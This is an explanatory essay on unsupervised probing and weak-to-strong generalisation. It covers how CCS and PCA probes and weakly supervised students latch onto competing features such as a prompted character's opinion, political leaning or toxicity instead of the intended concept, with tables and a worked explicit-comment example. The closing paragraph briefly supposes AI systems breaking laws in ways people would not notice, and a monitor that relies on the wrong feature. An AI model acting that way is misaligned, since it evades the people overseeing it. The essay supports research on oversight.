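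In a more realistic test, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice about whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe might only be detecting whether Alice's word matches the last word of the text. With an instruction-tuned model, Alice had to repeat the opinion several times before the result was as clear.

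Their third test is the most relevant to weak supervision. The model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Alice gave no opinion on the text that the model had to classify. Even so, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given about companies. The other methods mostly stayed accurate. If a model represents what a flawed person would answer, a search for consistent answers can find that person's answers instead of the true ones.

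Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have similar trouble. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from keeping track of what many groups believe, and each group's beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, propose a remedy that does not require naming the competing feature. They average the activations for the two texts in each pair, which should cancel out the difference between true and false answers, and group similar averages into clusters. They then normalise each cluster separately before training the probe.

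A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the difference between the two texts in a pair, measured along one direction, depends on both the review and Alice:

| | Alice says positive | Alice says negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 4 | −2 |
| Negative review | 2 | −4 |

If all four cases are equally common, the overall average is zero, and a probe that separates values above zero from values below it separates the cases by Alice's opinion. If the clusters match Alice's two opinions, their averages are 3 and −3. Subtracting each cluster's average from its values puts both kinds of positive review at 1 and both kinds of negative review at −1, so the same probe now separates positive reviews from negative ones.

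Laurito and colleagues repeated the film review experiments with Mistral 7B:

| Added feature | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Normalisation within clusters | Probe trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The remedy recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases, but the competing feature was less of a problem than in the earlier study. In Mistral, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, even with ordinary normalisation.

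Clustering made almost no difference when the problem was the wording of the prompt. On a set of claims designed to trick models, Laurito and colleagues found that PCA was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate with an instruction to interpret the claims literally and avoid common myths. Both figures were the same with and without clustering. So even when a supervisor can name the concept, the results may depend on how they phrase it.

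### When the prompt names the concept

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more natural competing features, mostly with prompts that named the intended concept. Some methods prompted Llama 3.1 8B for an answer, with or without examples, and others trained linear probes on its activations. Only methods included as performance ceilings used labels from the task itself.

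In the maths experiment, the prompt gave a professor's answer, and the professor's agreement lowered most methods' accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also tried normalising within clusters here, but it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. One possible reason is that the professor's agreement may not have produced neat clusters, since the professor gave a different number for each problem, while Alice's opinion came in only two fixed forms.

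Two other experiments used features that were already in the data. LIAR is a set of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed political leaning, as intended. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all methods still followed political leaning more closely than correctness, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes.

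The second experiment used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). People had rated the comments for toxicity and several related properties. In separate tests, Canavan and colleagues asked the model whether a comment was toxic and whether it was sexually explicit. When the prompt asked about explicitness, all but one of the methods that used no task labels tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, uses them in its next prompt, and repeats this several times.

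Naming the concept was therefore often not enough to select it. The political result has another possible explanation. Checking a politician's claim takes facts that a model of this size may not have learned, so the model might use political leaning because it cannot determine whether the claim is correct, rather than because leaning is more salient. This explanation is less likely for explicitness, which is usually apparent from the comment itself.

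None of these methods involved fine-tuning on weak labels. Even poor labels contain some information about which comments are explicit, and that might be enough to correct the model's bias toward toxicity. Whether it is enough should depend on how the label errors relate to toxicity.

### Weak labels and a competing feature in images

The closest test of actual training on weak labels comes from image recognition. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) used Waterbirds and three other datasets in which a competing feature, usually the background, normally matches the label. They had a weaker pretrained image model label pictures for a stronger one, and trained only the final layer of each.

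They varied the share of unusual pictures, such as landbirds on water, separately in the supervisor's training data and in the student's. Students gained most over their supervisors when the two shares were similar. In a simplified linear model with plenty of weak labels, where the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the student's advantage is proportional to

k − 1 + ((½ − a)² − (b − a)²) × r

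Here a is the share of unusual examples in the supervisor's data, b is their share in the student's, and r measures how far apart the usual and unusual examples are. The number k is at least 2 and is larger when the supervisor represents the competing feature in a more complicated way. Half of the test examples are unusual. With a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and k = 2, the advantage is 1 − 0.08r, so the student does worse than its supervisor when r is above 12.5.

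The formula implies that a developer who responds to a known competing feature by collecting more unusual pictures for the student can reduce the student's gain. This happened on all four datasets when the supervisor had learned from data with few or no unusual pictures, presumably because the supervisor labels those pictures worst.

Liu and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't require knowing the competing feature. After training the student on the weak labels, they keep the examples on which it is most confident and train it again on those, using a loss that gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns low probability. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, the confident examples included fewer of the unusual pictures, so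 the method partly undid the balancing.

This result is encouraging because it shows that a student can sometimes cope with an unnamed competing feature. But the experiment kept the pretrained features fixed, so it doesn't show that anyone can raise the right concept's salience without naming it.

### A worked case: explicit comments

Suppose a company wants a classifier for sexually explicit comments and gets its labels from a hurried moderator who tends to confuse explicit comments with toxic ones. In an invented sample of 1,000 comments, half are explicit:

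| Type of comment | Number | Moderator marks as explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and toxic | 400 | 400 |
| Explicit but not toxic | 100 | 40 |
| Toxic but not explicit | 100 | 60 |
| Neither | 400 | 0 |

The moderator labels 880 of the 1,000 comments correctly, or 88%. A student that learned explicitness would classify every comment correctly but agree with only 88% of the moderator's labels. A student that learned toxicity would agree with 92% of the labels but classify only 80% of the comments correctly. If the strong ceiling is 100%, the second student's PGR is (80 − 88) / (100 − 88) = −67%. Toxicity fits the labels better than explicitness does and, if Canavan and colleagues are right, is also more salient.

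Explicitness doesn't seem to be intrinsically harder to learn. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) compares many classifiers trained on the human ratings and finds explicit comments slightly easier to classify than toxic ones. A model can learn the concept from good labels, but may not look for it unprompted.

Generative fine-tuning would need only the comments, but the real collection poorly reflects what the company wants. Duchêne and colleagues count 159,782 toxic comments and 5,127 explicit ones among about 2 million, or roughly 31 toxic for every explicit one. Training a model to predict this text could make toxicity more prominent than explicitness. Even if it made both more prominent by the same amount, the toy model suggests the student would learn faster without becoming more accurate.

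Whoever writes the documents would have to explain how sexual explicitness differs from toxicity. Useful examples might include frank but friendly medical advice, which is explicit without being toxic, and insults with no sexual content. Documents that discuss explicit comments mainly as a form of abuse could instead strengthen the link between the two concepts.

A prompt needs only the words "sexually explicit", but most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested failed to follow such a prompt. Adding that rude comments don't count unless they are sexual might help, but then the developer has to know that toxicity is the problem.

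Steering needs contrasting examples. If the developer sorted them by the moderator's labels, a direction based on the group averages would track toxicity more than explicitness. Of the 500 comments the moderator marked as explicit, 88% are explicit and 92% are toxic. Of the other 500, 12% are explicit and 8% are toxic. The groups therefore differ by 76 percentage points in explicitness and 84 in toxicity. With correct labels, they would differ by 100 points in explicitness but still by 60 in toxicity, because most explicit comments in the sample are also toxic. To isolate explicitness, the developer would have to match the two groups for toxicity.

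Methods that act on the unwanted concept require the developer to know that the concept is toxicity. With an inoculation prompt, the developer could tell the student to mark toxic comments as explicit during training. Concept ablation would remove a direction for toxicity, which would also remove some of the information about explicitness if that direction overlaps with the one for explicitness.

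### Easy examples and combined predictors

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways of finding the right concept when a name is not enough. One combines unsupervised methods with correct labels for a much easier task. These methods find concepts that are salient in the hard examples, and the easy labels help rule out the wrong ones. The simplest version trains a single probe to minimise the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones.

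The other approach is to combine many probes, in the hope that at least one tracks the right concept. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 of them, either random probes or the main directions from PCA. In one version, each probe votes on the training examples, and the method reverses any probe that disagrees with the running total more than half the time. This needs no labels, but it may favour whatever feature most of the probes share.

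A third version uses the easy labels to weight the probes. Each probe gets a score A, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, and a weight proportional to

exp(10 × (A − 0.5))

A probe that scores 0.9 on the easy examples therefore gets e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of one that scores 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

Combinations of PCA probes avoided following political leaning on LIAR but did not solve the problem with the comments. Bootstrapped prompting did better on the comments but still followed political leaning on LIAR. No method reliably handled all the competing features.

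The choice of easy examples may explain part of this. Canavan and colleagues used statements about which of two numbers is larger. These can help a method find truth in general, but they contain no information about how explicitness differs from toxicity. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* also warns that training on easy examples works poorly when the hard examples are different enough.

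A developer could choose easy comments instead. If every explicit comment were also toxic and the rest were neither explicit nor toxic, a toxicity probe would score as well as an explicitness probe and get the same weight. If the set contained only friendly explicit comments and non-sexual insults, the toxicity probe would rank the insults above the explicit comments and get almost no weight. A few clear examples might therefore be enough to select the right concept, but only if the developer already knows which concepts to separate.

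### Why a failure may go unseen

A developer who could check the finished classifier against correct labels would notice that it had learned toxicity. Without correct labels, the usual checks can favour the wrong student. In the invented sample, the toxicity student would score 92% on held-out labels from the same moderator, and the explicitness student would score 88%. A developer who used those labels to choose between methods, or to decide when to stop training, would end up with the worse student.

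Burns and colleagues suggest looking for properties of the intended concept that a developer could measure without correct labels. The student should be able to disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, the concept should be natural to the model, and the student's answers should be consistent. But the toxicity student could appear to pass all three checks. It disagrees with the moderator about 80 comments, and only someone with correct labels could tell that the moderator is right each time. Toxicity is natural to the model, and a toxicity classifier can be perfectly consistent. The human labels for the blog posts were also perfectly consistent, despite many errors.

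Burns and colleagues list estimating a student's error without labels as an open problem. Better training methods can make correct labels less important. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using correct labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 percentage points without the confidence term, but only by about 5 with it.

For explicit comments, the developer can train one student that seems to follow explicitness and another that seems to follow toxicity, then ask a careful person to judge comments on which they disagree. The invented sample has 200 of these, and checking ten or twenty would probably be enough to choose between the students. But someone has to suspect toxicity first, and the competing feature may be one that nobody has thought of. In a blog post about their study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026),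 Canavan and colleagues partly attribute poor results at detecting malicious computer commands to features such as the length of the answer.

The solution also fails if no one can judge the disputed cases, as might happen with a million lines of unfamiliar code. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a model to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The detector could rely on the wrong feature and still appear to work until it missed something catastrophic. They recommend first testing methods on datasets that have correct labels and contain the competing features developers expect in practice. This can expose a method that easily learns the wrong feature, but good results would not guarantee that it will find the right concept when nobody can check.
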